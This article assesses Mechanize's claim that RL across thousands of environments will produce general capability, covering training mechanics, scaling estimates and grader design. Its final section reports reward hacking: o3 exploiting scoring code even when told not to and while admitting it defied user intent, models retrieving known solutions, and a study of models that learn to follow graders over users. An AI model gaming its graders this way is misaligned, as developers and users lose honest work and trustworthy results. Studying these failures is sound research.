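# Critiques of Mechanize's claim that reinforcement learning on many task environments will produce broadly capable AI

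## What Mechanize predicted and what the prediction depends on

Mechanize is a San Francisco company that builds simulated workplaces in which AI models practise programming and office work. Its founders, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, announced it in April 2025. That June they published a forecast about reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores its attempts receive. Models so far had practised on a narrow range of tasks. The founders argued that training them on thousands of varied tasks would give them abilities that carry over to tasks they had never practised, much as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could do many things it had not been specifically trained to do. The leading AI labs are making a similar bet on a far larger scale. Most critics of the idea have the labs in mind and do not mention Mechanize.

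### How the training works

A language model is first pre-trained on a very large body of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually comes next slightly more likely. People don't have to write questions or grade answers, because the text already contains each next token.

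Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes afterwards. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe its parts. A task consists of a prompt and a grader, a program or second model that scores the attempt. The RL environment is the setting for the attempt and the actions the model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons. In one of their examples, a code repository has a bug. The environment supplies an operating system and tools, the prompt asks for a fix, and the grader checks whether a set of tests now passes. A score that a program can compute this way is called a verifiable reward.

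Suppose the model makes 64 separate attempts at that bug. Each complete attempt is called a rollout, and the rollouts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. Eight of them pass the tests and score 1, and the other 56 fail and score 0, so the average is 0.125. Under GRPO, a widely used algorithm for this kind of training, the training program subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, here about 0.33. Every passing rollout gets a value of about +2.6 and every failing one about −0.4. The program then changes the weights to make the tokens in passing rollouts more probable and those in failing rollouts less probable, in proportion to these values. All of the thousands of tokens in a rollout get the same value, whether or not they helped fix the bug.

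If all 64 rollouts get the same score, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Suppliers therefore have to set the difficulty carefully. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, and one said that a task might be discarded once the model passes it about 70% of the time. RL needs a model that already knows something for the same reason. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) point out in *How to fully automate software engineering* that learning from human data first keeps a model from failing every task and getting no useful signal.

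Feedback is also much scarcer in RL than in pre-training. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord observes that a model in pre-training gets a token's worth of information for every token it produces, while in RL on machine-checkable tasks it can produce thousands or millions of tokens before it reaches a result.

### The analogy with GPT-3

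Before GPT-3, a developer who wanted the best performance on a language task, such as translation or question answering, would pre-train a model on general text and then fine-tune it on examples of that task. GPT-3, which differed from earlier models mainly in scale, made much of this fine-tuning unnecessary. It could do many tasks ("task-agnostic") after seeing a handful of examples in its prompt ("few-shot"), and it often beat models that specialists had carefully tuned.

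*The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that RL has not yet had its GPT-3 moment. Labs tune a pre-trained model on narrow tasks in specialised environments, and the resulting skills are brittle, with performance dropping quickly outside the situations the model trained in. The essay predicts that massive training across thousands of diverse environments will give models "strong few-shot, task-agnostic abilities", so that they can quickly learn tasks unlike any they have practised. It gives no date beyond "soon" and no test score that would count as success.

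The founders expected more environments to cure brittleness because they saw poor generalisation as "a data problem, not an algorithms problem", as they had written a few weeks earlier in the essay on software engineering. In their view, a model trained on a few tasks can do well by overfitting to them, but as the environments become richer and more varied, training starts to produce models with more general competence. Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025), in *Sweatshop data is over*, add a historical comparison. AlphaGo Zero, Google's Go-playing system, used more training compute than GPT-3 but could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays, translate and program. They attribute the difference mainly to training data.

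The comparison shows that a large amount of compute will not produce breadth by itself. It is weaker support for the claim that RL on varied tasks will produce breadth, because AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 differed in training method as well as data. AlphaGo Zero learned by RL from games against itself, while GPT-3 learned by predicting human text. GPT-3's breadth is therefore evidence about varied data combined with next-token prediction, and it is still disputed whether varied data has the same effect in RL.

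### Ten thousand years of practice

The June essay measures the amount of practice material it calls for in task-time, the time people would need to do the tasks in a training set. It starts with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, which by Mechanize's figures trained on roughly 600,000 maths problems. At five minutes each, those problems would take 50,000 hours, or just under six years of continuous work. By comparison, GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, which people would need tens of thousands of years to write.

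The essay then asks how much task-time RL would need if labs spent as much compute on it as they now spend on pre-training a leading model. It puts DeepSeek-R1's RL stage at 6 × 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic unit of computation) and the target at about 6 × 10²⁶, a thousand times more. The relation behind the estimate is simple:

RL compute = task-time × epochs × group size × compute per rollout for each year of task-time

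Epochs are passes through the task set, and group size is the number of rollouts per task. If everything on the right-hand side except task-time stays as it was for DeepSeek-R1, a thousandfold increase in compute needs a thousandfold increase in task-time, from six years to 6,000. Mechanize rounds this to the order of 10,000 years and says it has little data on how epochs and group sizes will change.

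The estimate depends heavily on those assumptions. If future runs used twice as many rollouts per task, and each rollout used twice the compute, 1,500 years of material would use the same compute budget. If DeepSeek-R1 drew on fewer problems than Mechanize supposes, the requirement shrinks in proportion. Barnett and colleagues compare their total with the work that went into Windows Server 2008 or the video game GTA V, each of which they put at around 10,000 years of human effort. The units may not match, since their six years for DeepSeek-R1 count every hour of the day, while estimates for software projects normally count working years. At 2,000 hours per working year, 6,000 round-the-clock years are about 26,000 working years, though the difference hardly matters for an estimate this rough.

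The 10,000-year figure is the quantity of tasks that a given compute budget could use up. The essay does not derive it from any measurement of how generalisation improves as the number of tasks grows, so 10,000 years could turn out to be more than enough or far too little.

Even so, it shows why the supply of tasks worried the founders. Six thousand years is about 53 million hours. If the average task took a person eight hours, a lab would need some 6.6 million tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted prices between $200 and $2,000 per task, so the total cost would be between $1.3 billion and $13 billion. A large lab might be able to afford that. Barber and Denain cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. But hiring and supervising people to write millions of sound tasks would be harder, and the interviewees said quality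 control at scale was already the main bottleneck.

### Replication training

Pre-training could use the vast amount of text already on the internet. Barnett and colleagues propose using the internet's large supply of software in a similar way. In what they call replication training, a model has to rebuild an existing program, or one feature of it, so that the copy behaves exactly like the original.

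One of Mechanize's examples is a command-line tool that encrypts and decrypts files and has about 10,000 lines of code. The model gets a detailed specification of what the tool does, and the grader has a reference implementation, which is a working version of the tool. The grader can run the model's program and the reference implementation on the same files with the same keys and compare the outputs. Encryption suits this test because a small mistake in the algorithm usually scrambles the entire output, which makes a nearly correct program easy to tell from a correct one. No one has to judge whether the code is good, because the grader only checks whether the two programs behave identically on the inputs the tests cover.

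The essay lists the skills such a task should teach:

- reading and understanding detailed instructions
- carrying them out precisely
- noticing earlier mistakes and recovering from them
- keeping up the same standard over a long stretch of work, comparable to months of human development
- pressing on through obstacles, where a weaker model would settle for something that merely looks good enough

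None of these is specific to encryption, which is the reason to hope they would carry over to other work. But the list leaves out deciding what to build, which the specification already determines in a replication task.

*Introducing GBA Eval* (Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2026), a later Mechanize project, gives an idea of what such a task looks like, although it does not use the term replication training. It asks models to write a Game Boy Advance emulator from scratch. An emulator is a program that lets a computer run the handheld console's games. The console has no internal source of randomness, so the same button presses at the same moments always produce the same game. The grader feeds recorded button presses to the model's emulator and to an established one, and compares their pictures frame by frame. The grading is ingenious, and it took considerable effort for a single task. Yang, Erdil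 and Besiroglu describe their approach as quality first and quantity second.

That emphasis had appeared by August 2025, when Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu argued in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (2025) that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. They expected a single rollout to reach about 500,000 tokens within a year. At 64 rollouts per task and $15 per million tokens, one task would use $480 of compute in one training run, or $2,400 over five runs. Saving money on the task itself would then make little sense, so labs would move from tasks that software generates in bulk to ones that experts build by hand.

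This is in slight tension with the June essay, which relied on the abundance of existing software for volume. Longer tasks reduce the tension, because 6,000 years of task-time would need only about 300,000 tasks if each took a person a month. But fewer tasks may also mean fewer kinds of situation, and variety was supposed to fix brittleness.

### The seller and its caveats

Mechanize has a commercial interest in its forecast. It makes environments for training and evaluating models with what Yang and colleagues call "top AI labs", under confidential terms, so a forecast that labs will need vastly more environments is also a forecast of demand for its product. Investors have taken the business seriously, and so has Google. In August 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reported that Google was discussing paying around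 $1.5 billion to license the company's technology and hire some of its staff. The hiring deal was complete by September, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese-language article relaying a Business Insider report. Besiroglu and more than ten engineers went to Google DeepMind, and Mechanize continued under a new chief executive. Both reports tie Google's interest to its weakness in coding models. The deal suggests that people who can build coding environments are valuable, but the June essay predicted much more than that.

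In the company's launch announcement, founders Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) set out to enable "the full automation of the economy". Their claims for replication training are more modest, and they had already made some of the objections that critics raise against the labs. In their June essay, they concede that writing thorough tests takes substantial engineering effort, and that exact copying of existing software is rare in ordinary programming. They doubt that replication training will be the last paradigm before the full automation of labour. They expect the resulting models to fall short of human open-ended ability, and they warn that a sophisticated coder will not necessarily be competent at management, or at planning outside narrow software domains.

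In a May essay, the founders wrote that checking whether code passes tests is far easier than grading whether it is maintainable, or whether an agent has served a customer who cannot say exactly what they want. In a July essay, they wrote that the progress made so far with verifiable rewards is necessary but "far from sufficient" for a world in which the quality of an action is often hard to verify. Their timelines are also long by the standards of the field. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* reports that Barnett expects agents that can handle any computer-based job in 10 to 20 years, while Besiroglu and Erdil expect them in 20 to 30.

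The claim at issue is only that training on enough varied environments will produce models that adapt quickly to tasks unlike any in their training. An argument that RL on gradable tasks will not automate every job therefore does not contradict the June essay.

### Three conditions

For the prediction to come true, a thousandfold increase in spending on RL compute must yield a large gain in ability, even though each long rollout may end in a single score. That gain must also be worth more than what the same money would bring elsewhere.

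The prediction depends on graders rewarding real success. If a model can score well by exploiting a flaw in the tests, which researchers call reward hacking, training with more compute will reinforce the exploit.

The prediction also depends on skills transferring to other kinds of work. A model that has learned to rebuild ten thousand command-line tools must also get better at work other than rebuilding software, including work for which nobody has written a specification.

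## How much capability additional RL compute buys

In autumn 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argued that labs would soon gain very little capability from each extra unit of RL compute. Ord was writing about OpenAI, xAI and the other big labs, and does not discuss Mechanize. His argument is still directly relevant, because Mechanize's forecast depends on a thousandfold increase in RL compute producing substantial capability gains. Ord estimates how much information a model can learn from a rollout, and separately uses charts published by OpenAI to estimate how much capability improves with RL compute.

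### Bits per rollout

A token gives a model new information only to the extent that the model could not predict it. Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative puts the maximum at about 16 bits per token, roughly the information needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of 100,000. A model that has already read trillions of tokens can predict much of what comes next, so Ord estimates that it gains about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training. As a rough check, Ord divides the storage capacity of GPT-4's weights, about 3 × 10¹³ bits, by its roughly 10¹³ training tokens and again gets 3 bits per token.

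A pass/fail grader gives at most 1 bit of information for a whole rollout. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable rollout length for models of the same generation as o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 1 million for software tasks that take a person an hour or two. At those lengths, RL provides 30,000 to 3 million times less information per token than pre-training. At Mechanize's own forecast of 500,000 tokens per rollout, it would provide 1.5 million times less.

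Even 1 bit is the best case. If the model passes a task with probability p, the average information in the result is the binary entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This reaches 1 bit when p is 50%. At 2%, about the lowest pass rate that Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted, the first term is 0.113 and the second 0.029, so a rollout yields about 0.14 bits on average. A pass yields 5.6 bits, but 49 rollouts in 50 fail, and each failure yields only 0.03. In supervised learning, the model sees the correct answer and can get −log₂ p bits from every example, as the essay *bits per sample* explains. At 2%, that is 5.6 bits per example.

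Tokens in a rollout also take more hardware time than tokens in a training text, because the model has to generate them one after another. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that this uses the hardware far less efficiently than reading existing text.

Ord concludes that the argument may "carry a lot less weight" than it first seems to. The figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less than they allow in either kind of training. A grader could give partial credit, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. Some bits are also more useful than others. It is nearly always useful to know whether a program works, but the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth very little, and pre-training uses compute on both.

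A reader of Ord's work raised a further problem. Suppose RL needs k times as much compute as pre-training to learn the same amount, and performance rises with the logarithm of compute C. Then

performance = a + b log(C/k) = (a − b log k) + b log C

The factor k shifts the whole line without changing its slope b, so a constant inefficiency, however large, can't explain why each further tenfold increase in RL compute should add less capability than a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. The inefficiency would have to grow during training to explain that.

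Ord accepted the point and suggested how it could grow. While DeepSeek-R1 was learning to reason, its answers lengthened from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 training steps. If length rises in proportion to steps, total compute rises with the square of the steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. That would halve the slope, a milder penalty than the one Ord infers from OpenAI's results.

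### What OpenAI's charts imply

Those results come mostly from AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published one chart of the model's AIME score against RL compute and another against inference compute, the computation a finished model spends on answering. Both compute axes are logarithmic and cover about a factor of 100. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, reads them as follows:

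- 100 times the inference compute lifts the score from about 20% to about 80%.
- 100 times the RL compute lifts the score from about 33% to about 66%.

The RL line is roughly half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many factors of ten. Going from 20% to 80% would need 10,000 times the RL compute. (Taken literally, 33 points per hundredfold increase gives about 4,300 times. Ord rounds the slope to exactly half, which is fair enough for numbers read off a chart.)

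A chart from the launch of o3, o1's successor, covers four orders of magnitude of RL compute, three from o1's training and one more from o3's. Over that range, the score on another version of AIME rises from about 26% to 88%, close to what the 10,000-fold rule predicts. The rule also implies that o3, with ten times o1's RL compute, should match o1's performance using about a third of the tokens, and OpenAI's comparison of the two models roughly agrees. GPT-5 needs about a third as many tokens as o3 on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. This is weaker evidence for the rule, because Ord does not know how much RL compute GPT-5 used and notes only that another tenfold increase would fit.

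To compare RL with pre-training, Ord uses a conversion from earlier research, which found that matching a 100-fold increase in training compute takes about a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. Pre-training compute grew roughly 100-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, matching one of those increases through RL alone would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. This estimate is only as reliable as its least reliable step, and the conversion does not come from o1 or o3.

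Scaling up RL initially added little to the total cost of training, because labs had spent so little on RL. In Ord's illustration, where pre-training costs 1, RL rises from 0.01 to 0.1 between o1 and o3, so the total rises from 1.01 to 1.1, or about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 2 to 11, a factor of 5.5, and the tenfold increase after that multiplies it by about 9. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4's RL already cost as much as its pre-training. Ord expected other labs to reach that point soon and wrote in October that one more tenfold increase would be the end of cheap RL scaling. By November, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord allowed for "another jump or two" from scaling RL by 10 or 100 times.

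### A thousandfold increase at those rates

Ord never applied these rates to Mechanize's proposal. At these rates, a thousandfold (10^3) increase in RL compute would give the same gain as about 32 times the inference compute (10^1.5, half the exponent) or 10 times the pre-training compute (10^1, a third of the exponent). That much pre-training compute is half of a GPT-sized step.

On Ord's own figures, the scale-up that Mechanize described is worthwhile, even if the gain sounds disappointing for something meant to be RL's GPT-3 moment. It would bring RL compute level with a leading model's pre-training compute, roughly doubling the total, whereas getting the same gain from pre-training would take ten times as much compute. The same figures don't justify a further scale-up of RL. By the time Ord wrote, labs had also already achieved part of the gain from Mechanize's scale-up, since they had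 moved well beyond DeepSeek-R1's level of RL compute.

The result is sensitive to the slope. The reader who objected to the information argument guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many factors of ten in compute as pre-training, compared with Ord's figure of 3. If that guess is right, a thousandfold increase in RL compute would be equivalent to a 32- to 100-fold increase in pre-training compute. A 100-fold increase is a full step between GPT generations.

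A larger difficulty in using Ord's curves against Mechanize is that they track one kind of task, competition mathematics, as OpenAI trains for longer. Mechanize proposed increasing the variety of tasks along with the compute, on the theory that narrow training makes the returns poor. That theory cannot be tested with a curve for a fixed kind of task. The same reader had a related reason to expect better data to steepen the curve. Early on, it was cheaper for labs to add compute than to add tasks, so models may have overfitted to the few tasks they had.

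### Replies about the slope and the ceiling

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI agreed with much of Ord's analysis but thought he was too confident in the 10,000-fold figure. It pointed out that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, that the charts have few points, and that outsiders can't see details that often change a scaling trend. Ord's November version partly resolves the first problem by including a copy of the o1 chart with relative compute marked, which confirms the factor of 100, but there are still few data points.

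Epoch AI also expected the slope to have improved since o3. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a tiny share of the budget. Researchers have since found better algorithms, and labs have built better and more diverse environments. Epoch AI thinks these environments account for a large part of the progress. This is close to Mechanize's own view, but Epoch AI offers it as a likely explanation and has not measured it.

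*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) measures the effect of algorithms at a much smaller scale, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training methods. Epoch AI notes that the paper's best recipe, ScaleRL, has more than twice the slope of GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. If o1's slope doubled, RL compute would improve performance as much as inference compute does, and Mechanize's thousandfold increase would produce a gain as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next. Nobody outside the labs knows whether an improvement found on an 8-billion-parameter model carries over to models like o3.

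The same experiments also suggest a limit. Khatri and colleagues found that the pass rate R follows an S-shaped curve as compute C grows:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches but never exceeds. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B sets how steeply the curve climbs. If a model starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60% and B equal to 1, it solves 40% of the problems at C_mid. Ten times that compute brings it to about 56%, and a hundred times to just under 60%, so the second tenfold increase adds about 3 points, compared with about 16 for the first.

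Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the second half. They found that many popular adjustments mainly change how fast a model nears its ceiling. Larger batches, longer reasoning and a different loss function raised the ceiling itself, and in one setup more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger base model also raised the ceiling and beat the smaller model's results with a sixth of the RL compute, so spending on pre-training also increases what RL can achieve later.

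The ceiling would make Mechanize's plan fail if labs spent a thousand times more compute on the tasks they already had. In these experiments, more compute meant more passes through the same set of roughly 52,000 maths problems, and the formula holds only for a fixed model and fixed training data. Mechanize wanted the supply of tasks to grow in step with compute, which might keep raising the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues trained one model on both mathematics and code, and its results in each followed a predictable curve. But they trained it on only two subjects rather than thousands of environments, and they measured the results on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems.

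Ord's other worry is that RL helps mostly by teaching models to reason for longer, which adds a cost to every use. In one comparison of two Claude models, the reasoning model used about 30 times as many tokens, and this accounted for more of the improvement than better answers at equal length. Epoch AI replies that such costs fall quickly. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, took 43 million output tokens with an OpenAI model from April 2025 and 5 million with one from that December, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI also observes that RL lets models do some tasks that no amount of inference compute would have made possible before. The 32-fold equivalence does not hold for those tasks.

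### Whether better environments would cause a jump

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted the forecast for a different reason. He thought environments had to keep improving just for AI progress to stay on its existing trend. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, he was responding to people who argued in September 2025 that labs had so far scaled RL with poor environments, and that progress would leap once they had good ones. He replied that the steady trend has always consisted of advances that looked huge to the people making them, and that better environments probably drove a good part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. If labs now put more effort into environments, he added, they will take it from other work that was nearly as productive.

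Greenblatt accepts that better environments will contribute substantially to progress until at least late 2026, and that labs could reasonably spend a billion dollars on them, but doubts Mechanize's prediction of a sudden jump. Greenblatt counts perhaps two breakthroughs in 20 years that clearly broke the trend, and tentatively lists the scaling of pre-training that began with GPT-1 as one of them. Mechanize's analogy therefore predicts a repeat of a very rare event. Greenblatt allows that this could happen if labs had got almost none of the value of good environments so far, but saw little public evidence for it. Greenblatt also agreed with the direction of Mechanize's essay on the price of tasks, but thought it overstated near-term spending on the average environment by perhaps ten times or more.

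AI progress sped up in 2026, at least at Anthropic. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, studied the company that October and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Greenblatt's default forecast of steady progress was therefore too low. The narrower claim about environments holds up better, because METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems doing AI research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below half and credits more of the acceleration to extra computing power for experiments. AI may also be speeding up the building of environments, but outsiders can't check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative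 (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

### The compute that labs used

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published figures that separate RL from pre-training better than Ord's charts could. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any RL. Lower is better. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison of the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on an index that Anthropic compiles from many capability tests:

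| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Before RL, o1 was level with GPT-4o. After RL, it scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5, which Ord describes as a further tenfold increase in pre-training, scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. OpenAI's first serious use of RL, together with the longer reasoning it made possible, therefore raised scores more than the increase in pre-training did, and used a small fraction of the training compute.

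The next step, from o1 to o3, took about ten times the RL compute and added 6.5 points, a smaller gain than the previous step. At Ord's rate, that much RL compute should be worth a third of a tenfold increase in pre-training, or about 3 points judging by GPT-4.5. The actual gain was about twice that, which suggests that Ord was somewhat too pessimistic, although part of it may have come from better algorithms or longer reasoning. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

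Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. Mechanize's target was 6 × 10²⁶ for the RL stage alone. The two numbers are comparable only if Anthropic's includes RL, which it does, according to a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter in the same discussion notes that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Anthropic's figure covers training each model but not the experiments that preceded it.

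For most Claude models, then, all of training took less than a sixth of the compute Mechanize expected labs to use for RL. Even if Anthropic had used all 10²⁶ FLOP for RL, that would be about 170 times DeepSeek-R1's amount, well short of the thousandfold Mechanize expected. Yet the models improved substantially. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language report on Kaplan's article, gives a score of 179.4 for Fable 5.2, nearly 40 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

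Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress, though he says compute is still perhaps the most important resource for research. If so, labs never had to reach 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, because Mechanize calculated that figure at the efficiency of DeepSeek-R1, and a better algorithm gets the same learning from less compute. Pre-training also improved, with Claude's loss falling from 0.279 in early 2025 to 0.237 with Fable 5.2, so RL can't account for all of the increase in scores.

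Mechanize's June essay also called for thousands of RL environments, and according to 机器之心, Kaplan writes that Anthropic runs that many. Anthropic reached that number without the thousandfold increase in compute for most of its models. Kaplan's figures do not separate the contribution of those environments from that of better algorithms and better pre-training.

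## Whether automated graders reward the intended work

Mechanize presents replication training as a way to grade code without relying on opinion. Barnett and colleagues call the grading criteria "objective and direct" because the copy either behaves identically to the reference program or it doesn't. But a grader can only run the two programs on a finite number of inputs, and a copy that matches the reference program on all of those may still behave differently on others.

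Suppose a model's copy of an encryption tool goes wrong on one input in a thousand. If the grader picks n test inputs at random, the chance that the copy passes every test is

P(pass) = (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If a mistake affects one in 1,000 inputs, 1,000 random tests have a 37% chance of missing it, and 3,000 still have a 5% chance. Random inputs are especially bad at exposing mistakes that occur only in unusual cases, such as an empty file or a damaged key, so an engineer has to think of those cases and write tests for them.

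A grader that only compares outputs also doesn't measure how well the code is written. A tidy program and a tangled one get the same score if their outputs agree, though the tangled one will cost its owners much more to change. One AI lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass a task's tests, but some make better design trade-offs than others. Long tasks may correct for this a little, because a model that does the equivalent of months of work has to build on its own earlier code and is more likely to fail if that code is tangled. But this incentive lasts only until the task ends, whereas people who didn't write the code may have to change real software years later.

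### How an exploit enters training

A model can also hack the reward without attempting the task, for instance by finding stored answers or tampering with the program that computes the score, whereas a model that writes a copy that fails on rare inputs has at least attempted it.

Suppose 2% of rollouts on a hard task solve it honestly and 1% pass by using an exploit. Out of 1,000 rollouts, 20 are honest successes and 10 are exploits, so a third of the rewarded rollouts reinforce the exploit. If GRPO scored all 1,000 as one group, each of the 30 would get the same value, about +5.7, because the algorithm uses only the score. If honest solutions and exploits then become more probable at the same rate, the model will eventually pass nearly every time but use the exploit in a third of its passes, which a chart of the pass rate would not show.

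The exploit's share of the rewarded rollouts is

share = e / (h + e)

where h is the rate of honest success and e the rate of successful exploits. With e at 1%, the share is 2% on an easy task that the model solves honestly half the time. On a task that it solves honestly once in a thousand attempts, the share is 91%. Hard tasks are therefore the most exposed, and long, difficult tasks are what Mechanize wants labs to buy.

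Models may also exploit graders more often as tasks get harder. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a benchmark on which models that did not hack standard tasks sometimes hacked more difficult versions of them.

Suppliers usually check a task's difficulty by requiring a minimum pass rate, but an impossible task can meet that minimum if models exploit flaws in its grader. One founder suggested that if no rollout passes, a second person should try to solve the task blind, to show that it is possible. If a few rollouts pass, someone still has to read them to find out how.

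### What suppliers and evaluators found

The people Barber and Denain interviewed, nine in calls and nine in writing, consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of a good environment. They warned that a model asked to fix a bug might look up the solution online or find a later version of the code that already has the fix. A founder said checking a task against hacking takes "many many iterations". Some interviewees sell environments and have a reason to stress how hard good ones are to build, but researchers at labs raised the same concern.

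Repeated checking is difficult to sustain as orders grow. One researcher worried about contractors having language models do their work. Another complained that suppliers use AI to hastily build website clones that are too buggy to train on. Barber and Denain add that models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, though the problem was still a top priority.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluator METR, reports how often OpenAI's o3 hacked its reward on two sets of tasks. An early version of o3 did so in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of mostly software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests that o3 may have hacked more on RE-Bench because it could read the entire scoring program there, or because the tasks were harder. The model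 also worked through different software on the two sets. In these tests, o3 received no reward for its scores, and METR takes the hacking as evidence of what the model had learned in training.

The true rates may be higher. METR used an AI monitor and a search for suspiciously high scores to look for hacks in the same runs of an older Claude model. Both methods found the same two hacks, the monitor found two more, and the search found one that the monitor missed.

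o3 often hacked even though it could tell that users did not want it to. On one task, METR varied the instructions and ran each version 20 times. o3 planned a hack in 80% of runs with the original prompt, in 80% when told not to cheat, and in 95% when told to use only methods the designer had probably intended. (With 20 runs each, these differences could easily be chance.) After one hack, METR asked the model ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. METR knew of only one similar case among the people who had attempted its tasks, although they were paid more for higher scores. A better understanding of instructions will therefore not be enough to stop hacking.

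The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Rogero reports METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. In June, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. But in the SpecBench study, more capable models hacked less.

Another result in Rogero's survey points to a problem for replication training. Cursor, a coding tool company, had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a software benchmark. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Replication training uses programs that already exist, and the source code of many is public. A lab can disconnect the internet and restrict access to the reference program, but it cannot easily remove code the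 model memorised in pre-training. A model that recalls the program will pass without practising most of the skills the task was meant to teach.

### When satisfying the grader becomes a general strategy

Graders have different flaws, so an exploit that works on one task may be useless on the next. The more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards, and then doing it, would carry over between tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward hacking. A model can hack out of habit, for example by always skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about the grader. A reward-seeking model may work honestly wherever it expects honesty to score well.

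This makes reward-seeking hard to detect, because it looks like good behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. In their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy read that graders reward a certain way of writing a loop in Python while users prefer another, and the other copy read the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

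gap = rate(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − rate(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer f)

where each rate is how often that copy's code has feature f. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader. Setting the grader against users matters because a model that learned only about the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several stages of a capabilities-focused o3 training run with no safety training. The model's tendency to follow the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, rose during RL. When they tested conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little.

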